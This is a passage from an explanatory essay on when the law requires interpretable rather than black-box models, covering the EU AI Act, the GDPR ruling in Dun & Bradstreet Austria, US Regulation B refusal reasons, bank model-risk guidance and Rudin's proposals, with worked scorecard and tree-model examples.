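The employer can find out how often this matters by comparing both models with human decisions on 1,000 applications. Suppose the language model gets 960 right and the small model 930, and they disagree on 60. The language model is right in 45 of those cases and the small one in 15, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Someone can read the 60 applications in an afternoon. If most of the small model's mistakes involve one kind of phrase, adding that phrase as an input may close much of the gap. If the mistakes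 have nothing in common, the task probably needs a model that uses context.

In that case the employer could still have the language model answer six yes-or-no questions about each application, such as whether the applicant has a nursing licence, and use a scorecard to turn the answers into a decision. If each answer is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right for about 83% of applicants. That is lower than 960 out of 1,000, but many wrong answers wouldn't change the decision, and an applicant could spot a wrong one without knowing anything about the network that produced it. The model also couldn't add a requirement about programming unless programming experience influenced one of its six answers, which a person can check by comparing the answers with the applications.

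## Laws that set the requirement by use

European and American law already requires more explanation from an employer or a lender than from a postal service. The main rules require explanations, but none requires an interpretable model. They differ in how closely an explanation must match what the model computed.

### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the act lists these uses, which include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not sorting letters. Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

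*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text with the 2026 amendments, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests and which known circumstances may lower that accuracy. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore sell either a scorecard or a black box with an explanation program, and the article sets no standard for the program's fidelity to the black box.

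*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people their own right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on an Annex III system and the decision significantly harms them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. Because the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, it normally doesn't entitle a patient to an explanation of what a medical device predicted.

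Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 13 follows these dates. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the amendment did not change the Act's general starting date. The right may already exist, but it concerns high-risk systems, whose rules start later.

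### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A lender cannot avoid this by buying its scores from another company. The law firm Arthur Cox recounts in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

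In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally and sent her a score, but the score indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received enough information, and she later went back to court because Dun & Bradstreet had sent her nothing more.

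An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored needed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. For a scorecard, that would be the whole card. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

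The CJEU held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from this duty. However, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

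Publishing a model therefore doesn't satisfy the GDPR if the person affected can't follow it. An additive model with 4,000 terms would probably fail for the same reason as 300 trees. The ruling also partly answers Rudin's complaint that it was unclear whether explanations under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful. Describing a procedure the company did not use is now clearly insufficient. If the Austrian court confirms there were two conflicting results, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the one that lost the customer her contract. But the judges did not say how close an approximation has to be.

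The customer can hardly test the explanation herself. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally barred access in such cases. An authority that obtained the model itself could check the explanation by running the model on altered data.

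The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the changes were still under negotiation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, as the trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason.

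The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor such as the age of her car even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help her.

The duty in Regulation B remains, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of the guidance around it. Its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, which it withdrew on 12 May 2025 along with many other documents. According to the NCLC, a consumer law organisation, the CFPB did not question the content of the documents in its notice of withdrawal.

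The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau removed the provisions supporting liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Lenders now have less reason under this regulation to check a model for this effect, but they must still explain each refusal.

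Bank supervisors focus on the risk to the bank, which can lose money if a model is bad. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They advise banks to test a model more rigorously the more complex it is and the more their business depends on it. Reviewers should check that the model's design is sound. Where they can't easily do this from theory, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They also expect banks to compare predictions with outcomes. A bank can follow this advice with a black box, including one whose code a vendor keeps secret, as long as it develops an understanding of the model's design and performance.

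The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents. It is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

### One refusal under these rules

The loan applicant with three late payments and debt payments of 45% of her income had 3 points on the bank's scorecard, where more points are worse, and that was just enough for a refusal. To choose the reasons for its letter, the bank can compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The CFPB accepts both methods. The bank then reports the factors on which she did worst by comparison. The averages in the table are invented.

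| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Debt | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Age of accounts | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Accounts in good standing | −2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she has 1.8 more points for late payments and 0.8 more for debt. Compared with all applicants, the differences are 2.4 and 1.2. She did better than average on the other two factors, so both methods give late payments and debt as the reasons. In Europe, the bank could add that she would have passed with debt payments below 40% of income. All of this comes directly from the card, so there is no need to check whether the explanation is faithful.

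The bank's 300 trees don't assign points to individual factors, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation. The breakdown of her 68% vote, in which late payments added 31 percentage points and debt added 22, is an obvious candidate because the CFPB accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. For a scorecard, Shapley values measured from the average applicant equal the differences in the all-applicants comparison, such as 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 for late payments. The breakdown extends that comparison to a model in which factors interact. But the trees have no average points per factor, so the bank has nothing to compare the breakdown with and can't show that its results are substantially similar.

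American law requires a refusal letter to name the factors that actually counted. If the trees relied on debt but a surrogate relied on postcode, a letter naming postcode would be wrong even if the surrogate reproduced every refusal. An accurate letter can still be of little use to the applicant. Late payments and debt are the correct reasons whether the model refuses people for either problem or only for both together, so she can't tell from the letter whether paying off the debt would be enough.

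The CJEU's suggestion of describing what would have changed the result is more useful to her, but the bank has to rerun the trees to find the answer, because the breakdown doesn't show it. Suppose the bank refuses anyone for whom more than half the trees vote "default". Subtracting the 22 points for debt from 68% leaves 46%, which suggests that she would have passed with an average debt. But when the bank reruns her application with debt payments at 35% of income, the vote might fall only to 55%, and it might not drop below half until the payments are down to 28%.

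The explanation a borrower is owed can depend on a loan officer's part in the decision. Under the CFPB's commentary, if the score is inconclusive and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must cover both the score and the officer's judgement. In Europe, the GDPR right may not apply if the officer gives the score little weight, and Article 86 could then apply instead. Otherwise Article 86 adds little for borrowers, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

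### Rudin's two proposals

These rules leave the choice of model to the lender. Rudin suggests a law that would forbid organisations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation might count as false advertising. Her weaker proposal would allow the black box but require whoever introduces it to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

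Either law would require somebody to search for a good interpretable model, and Rudin places this burden on the organisations that produce black boxes. They know the data best, but they would profit from a half-hearted search. She expects the reporting requirement to make them more careful, because others could criticise a weak comparison. That works only if the critics have the data, and a bank's records, for example, are usually private. Researchers could find a short rule list to compare with COMPAS because records from Florida were public.

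Rudin admits that interpretable models can need more computing and expertise than black boxes, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. But she argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

A ban would also need a definition of equal performance, and Rudin does not propose a margin. Suppose a lender tests both models on 2,000 borrowers. The models disagree about 120 borrowers, and the black box is right about 70 of them and the scorecard about 50. The black box's lead is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.55 points, so it could be due to chance. With ten times as many borrowers and the same proportions, the standard error is about 0.17 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the law treated models as equal whenever a test found no clear difference, it would ban the black box for the lender with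 2,000 borrowers and allow it for the one with 20,000, although the lead is the same. Lawmakers would do better to set a margin for each use, based on the harm that additional errors cause.

Companies also object that a readable model gives away their trade secrets. Rudin grants that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple public model replaced its product. She regards this business model as part of the problem, because the seller profits from secrecy while mistakes in the score harm the prisoner. She proposes paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model, which she thinks would appeal to academics and charitable foundations. This seems feasible for a short rule list that courts can use for years. It suits a fraud detector less well, because someone has to keep retraining it as fraudsters change their methods.

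Secrecy also makes it harder for people to manipulate their scores. Rudin answers that if a score is well designed, the steps that raise it should also make someone a better borrower. The late-payments line on the bank's card arguably meets this test. The line for five accounts in good standing is more doubtful, because an applicant could open extra accounts to gain the points without becoming more likely to repay. The bank would have to drop or change such lines before publishing the card, which might make it less accurate.

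Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful problems. Her example is BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires, while people found ash on their cars. She thinks the company might never have developed its technology if it had been required to reveal its models. That loss might have been small, since a free government index would have given a reliable answer, but other products may have no such substitute.

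Requiring sellers to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative would discourage investment less than a ban, and lawmakers would not have to define equal accuracy. A court buying a model to predict rearrest could see that a three-line rule is as accurate, while a hospital could decide whether a small gain in accuracy is worth a less readable model. Article 13 already requires providers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions, so legislators could require the alternative's accuracy there too. To discourage half-hearted comparisons, they could let a regulator rerun them confidentially on the seller's data, much as the CJEU lets a court examine a trade secret without passing it on.
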